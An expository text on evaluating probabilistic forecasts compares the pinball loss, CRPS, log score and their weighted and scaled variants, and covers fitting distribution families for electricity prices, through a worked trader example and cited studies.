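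If we sort m simulated prices and treat the i-th smallest as the forecast quantile at level (i − ½)/m, twice the average pinball loss is exactly the CRPS of the simulated sample. The package uses an equivalent formula because comparing every pair of draws is slow. The sample's CRPS only approximates that of the fitted distribution, and it has random error that a grid of quantiles avoids.

### A worked example with the standard normal

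If outcomes come from a standard normal distribution, a forecast q of the quantile at level τ has an expected pinball loss of

φ(q) + q(Φ(q) − τ).

For the true quantile, Φ(q) equals τ and the second term is zero, so the expected loss of a correct forecast is the height of the normal density at the quantile. It is 0.399 at level 0.5, 0.175 at level 0.9 and 0.027 at level 0.99. For any other normal distribution, the expected loss is the value at the same level multiplied by the standard deviation.

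To average over all levels, substitute τ = Φ(z), so that dτ = φ(z) dz. The integral becomes

∫ φ(z)² dz = 1/(2√π) = 0.282,

and the expected CRPS is twice that, 1/√π or 0.564. The ideal forecaster in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues averaged 0.56 for this reason.

Averaging over a finite grid of levels only approximates the CRPS. Twice the average expected loss is about 0.617 over the nine deciles and 0.570 over the 99 percentiles. Both are too high because these grids underrepresent the levels nearest 0 and 1, where the loss is smallest. The placement of the levels can matter more than their number. The ten levels 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, each in the middle of a tenth of the range, give 0.568, which is closer to the CRPS than the value from the 99 percentiles.

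Scores from different grids are therefore not comparable. A perfect forecaster would score 0.617 on one study's grid and 0.570 on another's, so the apparent improvement of about 8% would come entirely from the change of grid. Scores within one study are comparable as long as every family uses the same grid.

The example also shows that the far tails contribute little to an equal-weight average. When the normal forecast is correct, levels above 0.9 make up 3.5% of the expected CRPS, and levels above 0.99 only 0.05%. Suppose the trader's distribution is correct except that she states €126.5 as the 99% quantile instead of €136.5. Her expected loss at that level rises from €0.53 to €0.63. But her average over the 99 percentiles, about €5.70, rises by only a tenth of a cent, so she probably wouldn't notice the mistake there, even though it could be her most expensive one.

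### Grids in current use

Energy forecasters commonly use the 99 percentiles. The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 scored entrants on them, and Berrisch and Ziel use them for gas. The M5 competition, in which entrants forecast Walmart's sales, used nine levels: the median and the ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. These levels run from 0.005 to 0.995.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams, asked for 23 quantile levels for deaths. These were every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, plus 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99. It asked for only seven levels for case counts.

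GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, two benchmarks used in 2025 and 2026 to compare general-purpose time-series models, score forecasts at the nine deciles. GIFT-Eval labels the result CRPS, although nine levels only roughly approximate it.

The next table applies these grids to a standard normal outcome. The fourth column is twice the average expected loss of a correct forecast. The last column gives the percentage by which the score rises if an overconfident forecaster states half the true standard deviation.

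| Grid | Levels | Levels at or below 0.025, or at or above 0.975 | Correct forecast | Increase if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciles (GIFT-Eval, fev-bench) | 9 | 0 | 0.617 | 6% |
| Percentiles (energy) | 99 | 4 | 0.570 | 8% |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub, deaths | 23 | 4 | 0.503 | 11% |
| M5 | 9 | 4 | 0.373 | 17% |
| All levels (CRPS) | infinitely many | 5% of the range | 0.564 | 8% |

The deciles and the M5 grid both have nine levels, but the same overconfidence raises the average pinball loss by nearly three times as large a percentage on the M5 grid. Nearly half of the M5 levels are far into the tails, where an overly narrow distribution does worst. A family whose tails are too light could therefore do well on the deciles and badly on the M5 grid.

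Forecast hubs settle on a grid of quantile levels in advance because teams often report quantiles instead of simulated draws. In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) explain that it can take a great many draws to describe a distribution, especially its tails. Hubs usually report the *weighted interval score*, a weighted average of the interval scores and the median's absolute error. With the usual weights, it is exactly twice the average pinball loss over the submitted levels. Bosse and colleagues note that it converges to the CRPS as the number of equally spaced intervals grows. The hub's extra levels near 0 and 1 break the equal spacing, which is why a correct forecast scores 0.503 in the table rather than closer to 0.564.

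An evaluator at a hub has only the quantiles that teams submit, but the trader has five complete fitted distributions and can compute any quantile. The 99 percentiles are a sensible default for her because they take little computation, their average loss is close to half the CRPS, and other energy forecasters use them. If she also has to withstand the worst evening in a hundred, she should look at the loss at level 0.99 separately or give the tails more weight.

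### Giving some levels more weight

An uneven grid like the M5's is already a way of weighting, but explicit weights are easier to understand and defend. Choose a function v(τ) that is never negative and define

2 ∫₀¹ v(τ) L_τ(F⁻¹(τ), y) dτ.

To compute the *quantile-weighted CRPS* on a grid, the trader multiplies each level's loss by a weight v(τ) before averaging. If v is 1 everywhere, she gets the ordinary CRPS. The weight τ² emphasises high prices, (2τ − 1)² emphasises both tails, and τ(1 − τ) emphasises the centre. For a correct normal forecast, the levels below 0.1 and above 0.9 together contribute 7% of the ordinary CRPS, but about 25% of the score weighted by (2τ − 1)².

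The weighted score is still proper because multiplying the loss at one level by a fixed number doesn't change which quantile minimises it. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, contrast such scores with an earlier weighted test based on likelihoods, which a forecaster could exploit by misreporting her beliefs.

However, the trader must not let the weight depend on the price that occurs. Suppose she cares about expensive evenings and scores only those on which the price exceeded €115.6. If her normal forecast is correct, this keeps one evening in ten, and the median price on those evenings is €122.9. Stating €122.9 every evening therefore gives the best expected score at level 0.5, although the true median is €90. The best forecasts at other levels shift upwards too. A forecaster who always predicts a price spike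 would beat one who states the true distribution. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

She should also avoid trying several weight functions and reporting the one that makes her favourite family win. Each of those scores would be proper if she had fixed it in advance. But with only a few hundred evenings, the differences between families are small and noisy, so a search over weights will tend to find one that favours a particular family by chance. She should base the weights on the decisions that depend on the forecast, and write them down before she scores anything.

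A trader who cares about particular prices has another option. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* puts the weight inside the second form of the score,

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

so that it depends on the price threshold x and not on the quantile level. According to scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules* (part of the documentation of a Python package), Matheson and Winkler suggested in 1976 that experimenters could give more weight to values of particular interest. To look only at prices above €200, she sets w to 1 above €200 and 0 below. This has the same effect as replacing every price below €200 with €200, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. It is still proper, because ordinary evenings count too. A forecaster who predicts a spike on such an evening pays for it.

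*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) argues that quantile weights are generally less useful than threshold weights, because they emphasise parts of the forecast distribution and not particular outcomes. That makes sense for weather, where the same wind speed damages a roof whatever the forecast was. It is less convincing for a trader who sets aside enough money each evening to cover all but the worst 1% of prices. She cares about the 99% quantile, which might be €130 on a calm evening and €400 on a volatile one. Threshold weights would suit her better if she instead held a contract that paid out whenever the price exceeded €200.

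## How the pinball loss differs from the CRPS and the log score

The average pinball loss over the 99 percentiles is close to half the CRPS, so the two scores will almost always rank the trader's five families in the same order. Using 99 levels instead of all of them introduces a small error, which can change the ranking only when two families have nearly equal scores.

The average pinball loss and the CRPS can rank forecasters differently when the grid of quantiles is coarse, stops short of the tails or has unequal weights. For example, the forecaster who copies the trader's nine deciles spreads the top 10% of the probability evenly between €115.6 and €1,000, while a colleague's only mistake is to state a mean of €95 instead of €90. If the trader's normal distribution is correct, the copier has the better expected pinball loss over the nine deciles, because she has all of them right. But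 her expected CRPS is about €2.80 worse than the trader's, and the colleague's is only €0.35 worse. The colleague also has the better average pinball loss when it is calculated over 99 percentiles.

The interval score is the extreme case because it uses only two quantile levels. These differences come from which levels each score covers, and a finer grid removes them. The log score differs from both the pinball loss and the CRPS in what it measures.

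### The log score

If a forecast has density f and the outcome is y, the log score is

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y),

with the natural logarithm, so that lower is better. The trader's normal forecast has a density of 0.0176 at €100, which gives a log score of 4.04. At €130 the density is 0.0027 and the log score is 5.91.

The log score needs a density, whereas the pinball loss needs only quantiles. All five of the trader's families have both, so she can use either score. If a forecaster publishes only a list of quantiles or a set of simulated prices, somebody has to construct a density before computing the log score. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, had to do this for every forecast they took from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The resulting log scores depend partly on how the conversion fills in the density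 between the quantiles and beyond the last one.

The pinball loss and the CRPS are in euros, but the log score has no such unit. If the trader switched from euros to cents, every density would fall by a factor of 100 and every log score would rise by log 100, or 4.6. A log score of 4.04 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, and log scores can be negative. Differences in log score between forecasts stay the same when the units change. A forecast whose log score is better by 0.1 gave the outcome a density about 10% higher.

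The log score is also *local*, meaning it depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. Suppose the price turns out to be €50. One forecaster spread the probability evenly from €0 to €100. Another spread half of it evenly between €25 and €75 and the other half evenly between €1,000 and €1,050. Both forecasts have a density of 0.01 at €50, so both get a log score of 4.61. But their CRPS values are €8.3 and €246, because the CRPS also depends on how far the rest of the probability is from the outcome.

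Some statisticians think a score should be local, meaning that it should depend only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Up to rescaling, the log score is the only proper local score when there are more than two possible outcomes. Buchweitz and colleagues point out, however, that scores derived from actual decisions are often not local. A shopkeeper who orders one unit too few loses less than one who orders fifty too few, but a local score doesn't reward a forecast for placing probability close to the outcome. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) uses the CRPS partly because it does reward this.

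If a forecast has zero density at the outcome, its log score is infinite. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly from 81 to 91 and the outcome is 95. Her CRPS for that forecast is 7.3, but her average log score will be infinite however good her other forecasts are. Defenders of the infinite penalty say that it makes forecasters think carefully about every possible event. Opponents reply that forecasters will add arbitrary tiny probabilities to avoid it. The trader can ignore this dispute, because each of her distribution families has a positive density everywhere.

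### One surprising outcome

The families' tails still strongly affect the log score. Suppose one forecaster states a standard normal distribution and another a standard t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The table gives their scores for four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Log score, normal | Log score, t | Normal minus t | CRPS, normal | CRPS, t | Normal minus t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
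| 0 | 0.92 | 0.98 | −0.06 | 0.23 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2.71 | 0.21 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 5.93 | 7.49 | 4.44 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 50.92 | 9.13 | 41.79 | 9.44 | 9.27 | 0.17 |

At an outcome of 5, the two forecasts differ by about 7.5 in log score and about 0.16 in CRPS. Their average pinball losses differ by 0.08, half the CRPS gap. With the trader's centre of €90 and scale of €20, an outcome of 5 is a price of €190 and the CRPS gap is €3.17.

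The figures 7.5 and 0.16 are in different units, so it is better to compare how many cases the normal forecaster would need to recover each loss. If outcomes are standard normal, she gains an average of 0.046 per case in log score and 0.0050 in CRPS. She would therefore need about 160 cases, on average, to recover from one outcome of 5 under the log score, but only about 32 under the CRPS.

The CRPS gap levels off because, for an outcome far outside a forecast's usual range, the CRPS is roughly the distance from the forecast mean to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. The first term is the same for both forecasters. The second is 0.56 for the normal and 0.74 for the t, so the t can gain at most 0.17 from an extreme outcome.

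The t's small CRPS advantage at 5 comes mainly from its greater overall spread. A standard t with 4 degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of 1.41. If we rescale it to match the normal's standard deviation of 1, the t still has the better log score at 5, by 6.3. But the normal now has the better CRPS, by 0.05, even though the probability of a value that high under the normal is less than one in three million.

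One reading of these numbers is that the CRPS is robust. Suppose the price was €109 and a clerk typed 190. That error could decide a whole year's comparison in favour of the t under the log score, but it would hardly change the CRPS. Kleen (2024), in *Scaling and measurement error sensitivity of scoring rules for distribution forecasts*, shows that gross measurement errors affect CRPS rankings less than log score rankings. One of his simulations uses data resembling US GDP growth, which statisticians frequently revise.

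The other interpretation is that the CRPS is insensitive to the tails. If the price really was €190, the evening was strong evidence against the normal distribution. A trader who relied on the normal would have kept almost nothing in reserve for such a price, yet the average pinball loss would barely penalise the normal for this. Bosse and colleagues warn that the CRPS can penalise extreme mispredictions quite lightly.

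Whether a robust score is appropriate depends on the data. Auction prices come from an exchange's own records, so gross errors should be rare and easy to check, and ignoring a price spike as a freak value would be hard to justify. A robust score is easier to justify for data from a noisy sensor or for preliminary economic statistics.

The size of the penalty also depends on the family. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, compare how fast the log score and the CRPS grow as the outcome moves away from the forecast. For a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the distance, while the CRPS grows linearly. For a Laplace forecast, both grow linearly. For a t forecast, the log score grows only with the logarithm of the distance. A single extreme outcome therefore worsens the log score of a normal forecast far more than that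 of a heavy-tailed one, so it can change which family is chosen.

The pinball loss at level 0.99 could be used for more sensitivity to the tails, but it is noisy. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, scored a correct standard normal forecast on 100,000 outcomes and found that the skewness of the scores was 1.9 for the CRPS and 18.3 for the pinball loss at level 0.99. At that level, most outcomes give a small loss and about one in a hundred gives a large one, so an average over a few months may include only one or two large losses.

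No average score can show whether a forecast is right about outcomes beyond the range of the data. If a correct forecast is mixed with a much heavier-tailed distribution given a tiny weight ε, its expected score hardly changes, but its most extreme outcomes follow the heavier tail. Some statisticians have concluded that average scores are unsuitable for extremes. In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) reply that the same change can give the forecast any variance, yet nobody stops scoring ordinary forecasts for that reason. They argue that the change can't be detected from n cases if nε is small. For a year of evenings and an ε of one in ten thousand, nε is about 0.04.

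### Likelihood and statistical power

The best argument for the log score is its link to likelihood. The likelihood of a series of independent outcomes is the product of the densities the forecaster gave them. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the total log score is minus the log-likelihood. Choosing parameters to minimise the log score is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, which is how most people fit distribution families.

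The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is therefore the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. At the outcome of 5, the t's density was about 1,800 times the normal's, so their log scores differed by the logarithm of 1,800, or about 7.5. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, when testing between two fully specified distributions at any permitted rate of false alarms, no test has a better chance than the likelihood ratio test of detecting that the alternative is true.

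To examine what this means for forecast comparisons, Lerch and colleagues simulated standard normal outcomes and compared the correct forecast with a t distribution that had 5 degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance. A test based on the average difference in log scores came close to the highest power the lemma allows. Tests based on scores that emphasise the tail did not generally do better, even though one might expect the tails to distinguish a normal from a t.

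In this setting, if outcomes are independent, the correct forecast's expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 270 cases under the log score and about 550 under the CRPS. A trader with one year of evening data would have a reasonable chance of seeing the difference with the log score, but a much smaller chance with the average pinball loss.

The lemma assumes that one of the two candidates is the true distribution, which is unlikely for real prices. Lerch and colleagues acknowledge this condition but cite work showing that small departures from it reduce the test's power only slightly. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that the lemma applies only if the test has exactly the stated rate of false alarms. Practical tests must estimate their critical value from the data, so they meet this second condition only approximately.

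A more basic reply is that a detectable difference may be worthless to the user. Suppose a forecaster takes the correct distribution and makes its density jagged, multiplying it by 1.5 over the first half of every cent and by 0.5 over the second half. No quantile moves by as much as a cent, and the trader's decisions would not change. The forecaster's expected log score still worsens by 0.14, slightly more than the 0.13 she would lose by overstating the standard deviation by 50%. The jagged density barely changes the expected CRPS, whereas the overstated standard deviation worsens it by €0.56 if the true one is €20.

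None of the five families has a jagged density, so the log score is unlikely to mislead the trader in this way. But the example shows why the log score's greater power to tell densities apart doesn't by itself make it the better choice for someone whose forecast errors cost money.

### Volatile periods count for more

Suppose the true distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, and a forecaster has the right mean but overstates σ by 10%. By the formulas Bolin and Wallin give for normal distributions, this mistake raises the expected CRPS by 0.0013σ. It raises the expected log score by 0.0085, whatever σ is.

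In euros, the same relative error carries a penalty of 1.3 cents on an evening when σ is €10 and 6.7 cents when σ is €50. Bolin and Wallin call this scale dependence. The log score is *locally scale invariant*, meaning that a small error of a given relative size carries the same penalty at every scale.

Scale dependence can determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose half the evenings are calm, with a σ of €10, and half are volatile, with a σ of €50. Forecaster A overstates σ by 20% on calm evenings and is right on volatile ones. Forecaster B is right on calm evenings and overstates σ by 10% on volatile ones.

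| | Extra CRPS per affected evening | Extra log score per affected evening |
|---|---|---|
| A, 20% too wide on calm evenings | €0.051 | 0.030 |
| B, 10% too wide on volatile evenings | €0.067 | 0.009 |

The CRPS prefers A, and so does the average pinball loss. The log score prefers B, whose relative error is half as large.

The problem arises when the scale varies between the cases being averaged. Kleen shows that rescaling all the data, for example from euros to cents, leaves the rankings by every commonly used score unchanged.

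Bolin and Wallin found an example in counts of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. They fitted one regression model to all the segments and computed the CRPS for each. Removing the 20 or so segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS, so a comparison of models by average CRPS on these data would depend heavily on fewer than a tenth of the segments.

Scale dependence also wastes information, because a few volatile cases can outweigh many calm ones. In another experiment, Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 values with changing volatility and compared the correct scale parameter with one that was too high and one that was too low. Choosing by the log score gave the correct value considerably more often than choosing by the CRPS.

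Sometimes the user wants the extra weight on volatile cases. If the trader buys the same amount of power every evening, a volatile evening puts more of her money at risk, and an average in euros should reflect that. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes. Weighting every county's relative error equally would give each person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one.

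The extra weight is less desirable when the trader wants to know which family describes prices well in all conditions. Similarly, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that for extreme rainfall, accuracy matters equally in wet and dry regions because drains and dams are built for local conditions.

Bolin and Wallin propose the *scaled CRPS* as a remedy. With the sign turned so that lower is better, it is

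SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the miss relative to the forecast's own spread. On its own, it would reward a forecaster for stating an enormous spread, so the second term charges for spread. The sum is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean and positive spread.

For the trader's normal forecast, E|X − X′| is €22.6. At a price of €130, E|X − y| is €40.3, so the scaled CRPS is 40.3/22.6 + ½ log 22.6 = 3.35. Overstating σ by 10% raises the expected score by 0.0033 whether σ is €10 or €50. The trader can compute the scaled CRPS without a density, because she can estimate both averages from her percentiles or simulated prices. In the experiment with changing volatility, the scaled CRPS chose the correct value about as often as the log score did.

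The scaled CRPS also has limits. It is undefined for a forecast that states a single price with certainty, because the spread is then zero, and its values are not in euros. A large enough miss can still dominate an average, because for a given forecast the score grows in proportion to the distance between the forecast and the actual price, as the CRPS does.

A simpler remedy is to divide each evening's pinball loss by a measure of scale that the trader fixes before the auction, such as the standard deviation of prices over the previous month. The average stays proper as long as the divisor is the same for every family and doesn't depend on the forecasts or that evening's price. The M5 competition similarly divided each product's losses by that product's average day-to-day change in past sales. Corani and colleagues tried several such divisors when choosing between two families for retail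 demand, and the choice stayed the same.

Dividing the CRPS by the forecaster's stated standard deviation would reward overstating it. If the true standard deviation is €20 and the forecaster honestly states €20 for a normal forecast, the expected CRPS is 0.56 times the stated value. If the forecaster states €40 instead, the ratio falls to 0.33, which is a much better score.

### Too wide or too narrow

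Proper scores also differ in how they treat forecasts that are too wide or too narrow. In the next table, the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of €20, and the forecast has the right mean.

| Stated standard deviation (€) | Extra expected CRPS (€) | Extra expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 0.030 | 0.0119 |
| 22 | 0.027 | 0.0085 |
| 40 | 1.83 | 0.32 |

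Understating σ by 10% raises the CRPS by 0.0015σ and the log score by 0.0119, and both scores penalize it more than overstating σ by 10%. But the understatement is a slightly larger error as a ratio, because dividing by 1.1 lowers σ by only 9%. Buchweitz and colleagues instead compare errors by the same factor in each direction, such as doubling and halving. The CRPS penalizes doubling σ twice as much as halving it, whereas the log score penalizes halving about two and a half times as much as doubling.

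For the CRPS, the result holds for any distribution that we stretch or squeeze. The extra expected CRPS is the integral of the squared difference between the forecast and true cumulative distribution functions, so swapping them doesn't change it. Stating a spread of €40 when the truth is €20 therefore adds as much to the expected CRPS as stating €20 when the truth is €40. That second mistake is the same as stating €10 when the truth is €20, except that everything is twice as wide, so it adds twice as much.

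The log score penalises understating the scale of a normal or Laplace distribution more than overstating it. For the Cauchy, which is a t distribution with one degree of freedom, it penalises both errors equally.

Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts when they ranked ten leading teams from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub by the log score and the CRPS. The four teams with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the log score, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS.

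They also compared each of 30 climate models' distributions of summer temperature extremes with observations, after correcting the mean. Where a model's distribution was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same factor, which improved the average CRPS for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, which improved the average log score for all 30.

Comparing families by average pinball loss therefore tends to favor narrow candidates slightly when none has the right spread. This is a reason to check the chosen family's coverage, especially if a trader will use its outer quantiles to decide how much money to set aside.

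### When proper scores disagree

If two proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently, it would help to know when this can happen. Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which it can't, provided that the expected scores exist and there is unlimited data:

- Each forecaster's model is correct for the information that she uses.
- The models have no estimation error in their parameters.
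- One forecaster knows everything that the other knows, and possibly more.

Under these conditions, the better-informed forecaster ranks higher under every proper score. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on which score is used, even with unlimited data.

A comparison of distribution families will hardly ever meet all three conditions. The trader gives every family the same information, so two families that produce different distributions can't both be correct. If one of them were exactly right, with no estimation error, every strictly proper score would rank it first, but the scores could still rank the others differently. With real prices, probably none of the families is exactly right, and the trader has estimated the parameters of each from limited past data.

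The CRPS and the log score can rank two forecasts differently when both are wrong. Suppose evenings are equally likely to be calm, with a standard deviation of €10, or volatile, with a standard deviation of €40, and nobody can tell in advance which. The mean is €90 in both cases. The true predictive distribution is a mixture of two normals, with a sharp peak and heavy tails. One colleague forecasts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €23, and another forecasts one with a standard deviation of €29. The first has the better expected CRPS, €15.44 against €15.59, and the second has the better expected log score, 4.79 against 4.86. Because these are expected scores, more data would not resolve the disagreement.

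Patton gives a more realistic example based on daily stock returns. He simulated 10,000 returns from a distribution with changing volatility and a long left tail. One forecast was a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the past 100 returns. The other was the empirical distribution of those returns. The normal had the wrong shape, while the empirical distribution was flexible but noisy.

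Patton used threshold-weighted versions of the CRPS to compare the normal distribution with the empirical distribution. The table shows the average score of the normal minus that of the empirical distribution, so a negative number means that the normal did better.

| Emphasis of the score | Normal minus empirical | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Left tail | 0.51 | empirical |
| Equal weights | −0.53 | normal |
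| Right tail | −1.62 | normal |

All three scores are proper, and the one that weights all quantiles equally is the ordinary CRPS up to a constant factor. The empirical distribution scores better than the normal only when most of the weight is on the left, where the normal misses the long tail. Under the other two scores, the empirical distribution's noise does more harm than the normal's wrong shape. The log score can't be used in this comparison because an empirical distribution has no density.

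The choice of loss can matter even for a single quantile. In another simulation, Patton compared a forecaster who knew how the mean return changed from day to day with one who knew how the volatility changed. At the 5% level, the one who knew the volatility did better under every loss Patton tried. At the 25% level, the ranking depended on which consistent loss he used, and it switched at a loss close to the ordinary pinball loss.

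Patton concludes that forecasters should know in advance which score they will be judged by. The trader can follow the same advice by choosing a score that suits the forecast's purpose before she compares families. She can still compute a second score as a diagnostic. If the two scores disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one of Patton's conditions has failed, and she should find out which part of the distribution is responsible. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement.

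The table matches common purposes to scores. Where it names the average pinball loss, it assumes a dense grid with equal weights.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Serve many decisions whose costs are in euros | Average pinball loss or CRPS | Volatile periods dominate |
| Serve one decision with known costs per unit | Pinball loss at the matching level | Ignores the rest of the distribution |
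| Compare forecasts published as quantiles | Average pinball loss on the published levels | Says little beyond the last level |
| Compare density forecasts with single best guesses | CRPS | Barely registers errors in the far tails |
| Limit the influence of recording errors | Average pinball loss or CRPS | Also discounts genuine extremes |
| Tell smooth densities apart with few cases | Log score | One bad data point can decide the result |
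| Penalise badly understated chances of extreme prices | Log score | Needs a density and clean data |
| Focus on prices above a fixed threshold | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Few cases carry most of the information |
| Give calm and volatile periods similar weight | Scaled CRPS or log score | Result is no longer in euros |

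## Fitting the candidate families

A family can lose a pinball comparison because it has the wrong shape or because the trader fitted it badly. To rule out a bad fit, she has to choose the shortlist, the explanatory variables and the fitting method carefully. She should make these choices on past data, without using the held-out evenings.

### Drawing up a shortlist

The *support* of a family is the set of values it allows. Electricity prices can be negative, which excludes the gamma and lognormal families but not the normal, Student's t or Johnson's SU. Partly for this reason, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues chose the normal and Johnson's SU for German prices in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (2022).

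A family that allows impossible values can still be usable if it gives them very little probability. For example, a normal forecast of wind speed with a mean of 8 metres per second (m/s) and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s gives almost no probability to speeds below zero, but lowering the mean to 1 m/s raises that probability to 25%.

The shortlist should also include a family that can be skewed either way. The gamma distribution is always skewed to the right, but the skewness of Spanish prices was negative in some years and positive in others.

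Past forecasts give a hint about tail weight. For each past evening, the trader can record the probability that a fitted normal gave to prices at or below the actual one. If the family is right, a histogram of these probabilities is roughly flat. In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) found that symmetric families with tails that are too light produce a W-shaped histogram, with too many outcomes in the middle and at both ends. Tails that are too heavy produce an M shape.

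Flexible families are harder to fit. When the data are close to normal, the estimated degrees of freedom of a t distribution can grow almost without limit, because increasing them further hardly changes the fit. Gebetsberger and colleagues' typical estimate at one weather station and lead time was several million. Such large values don't harm the forecast, but they can stop an optimiser from converging.

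Limiting the parameters helps with fitting. *NBMLSS* (Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino, 2024) keeps the scale of Johnson's SU above 0.001 and its tail parameter above 1, which stops the tails from becoming extremely heavy. Such limits are part of the candidate being scored, so if the data have heavier tails than the limits allow, the restricted family may lose a comparison that the full family would have won.

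Every shortlist needs a simple benchmark, such as the normal distribution or a forecast that assumes no distribution family. Marcjasz and colleagues built the second kind by adding randomly drawn past errors to the price from the previous day or week. Its average pinball loss was €3.59, against €1.30 for their best model. Yet its 90% intervals passed a coverage test for 23 of the 24 hours, more than any other model's, so a trader who checked only coverage would have chosen the worst forecast.

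### Giving every family the same information

In the earlier mixture of calm and volatile evenings, with standard deviations of €10 and €40, nobody could tell which kind was coming. Suppose the trader can now tell from the wind forecast. If the trader ignores the forecast, the best single normal has an expected CRPS of €15.44, and the exact heavy-tailed mixture lowers it only to €15.28. A normal whose standard deviation depends on the wind forecast lowers it to €14.10.

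The equations for location and scale should use the same explanatory variables in every family. If she included the wind forecast in the normal model but not in the t model, the normal would score better because of the extra variable. If she left it out of both, the t might score better only because its tails partly compensate for the missing variable.

The normal has no skewness or tail parameters, so she has to decide how much to let them vary. With ten variables and a constant in each equation, a four-parameter family has 44 coefficients, compared with 22 for the normal. She could start cautiously by keeping the extra parameters constant, as Gebetsberger and colleagues did with the degrees of freedom. They acknowledged that this might be too simple and that letting the degrees of freedom vary with the season would be more reasonable.

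### Maximum likelihood or the pinball loss

Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, minimises the average log score. The trader could instead minimise the average CRPS, or the pinball loss averaged over all past evenings and quantile levels. Waghmare and Ziegel treat all of these as cases of one method, which chooses the member of the family with the best average score on the data. If the family contains the true distribution and the score is strictly proper, the estimates approach the true parameters as the amount of data grows.

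A coarse grid of quantile levels can leave a family's parameters undetermined. The 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of a t distribution determine its centre and one width, but many combinations of scale and degrees of freedom give the same width. Adding the 1% and 99% quantiles distinguishes these combinations.

When the family is correct, maximum likelihood usually estimates its parameters more precisely than fitting by CRPS does from the same data. For a normal distribution, fitting by CRPS needs about 5% more evenings to estimate the mean with the same precision, and about 24% more to estimate the standard deviation. Likelihood therefore gives slightly better forecasts even when they are scored by CRPS. But with 365 evenings and a true standard deviation of €20, it lowers the expected CRPS by only about 0.2 cents.

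The choice of fitting method matters more when the family doesn't include the true distribution, because each method then leads to a different member of the family. Suppose the price is normally distributed around a mean of €90, with a standard deviation of €20 on 98% of evenings and €100 on the other 2%, and the forecaster can't tell in advance which kind of evening is coming. The next table shows the result of fitting two families to unlimited data.

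| Family | Fitted by | Fitted standard deviation (€) | Expected CRPS (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Likelihood | 24.3 | 12.54 |
| Normal | CRPS | 20.6 | 12.46 |
| Laplace | Likelihood | 24.4 | 12.50 |
| Laplace | CRPS | 24.5 | 12.50 |

The Laplace has the better CRPS if the trader fits both families by likelihood, but the normal does if she fits them by CRPS. Fitting by likelihood increases the normal's standard deviation to account for the rare volatile evenings, because its log score grows with the square of the error. The wider distribution then scores worse on the other 98% of evenings.

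However, fitting the normal by CRPS doesn't correct its tails. The true 99% quantile is about €143, but the normal gives €138 when fitted by CRPS and €147 when fitted by likelihood. A trader who uses that quantile to set aside money would be safer with the likelihood fit, even though its CRPS is worse.

Gebetsberger and colleagues compared the two methods on real temperatures from 11 stations in central Europe. They had 581,076 pairs of observations and forecasts made six hours to four days ahead. They used regressions to convert the average and spread of 50 runs of a weather model into a normal, logistic or t distribution. The logistic is symmetric with somewhat heavier tails than the normal.

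Minimizing the CRPS and maximizing the likelihood each did better on the score they optimized. With a normal distribution, the two methods gave clearly different forecasts. At an Alpine station, the CRPS fit had narrower 90% intervals at every lead time. At some lead times, those intervals contained too few observations, while the intervals from the likelihood fit contained too many. With a t distribution, the two methods gave nearly the same forecasts.

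The fitting method also affected how often the normal scored worse than the heavier-tailed families. When Gebetsberger and colleagues fitted both families by likelihood, the logistic had a better CRPS than the normal in 76% of the combinations of station and lead time, compared with 59% when they fitted both by CRPS. For the t, the figures were 86% and 80%. The heavier-tailed families still scored better in most combinations, but part of their advantage under likelihood came from how the normal was fitted.

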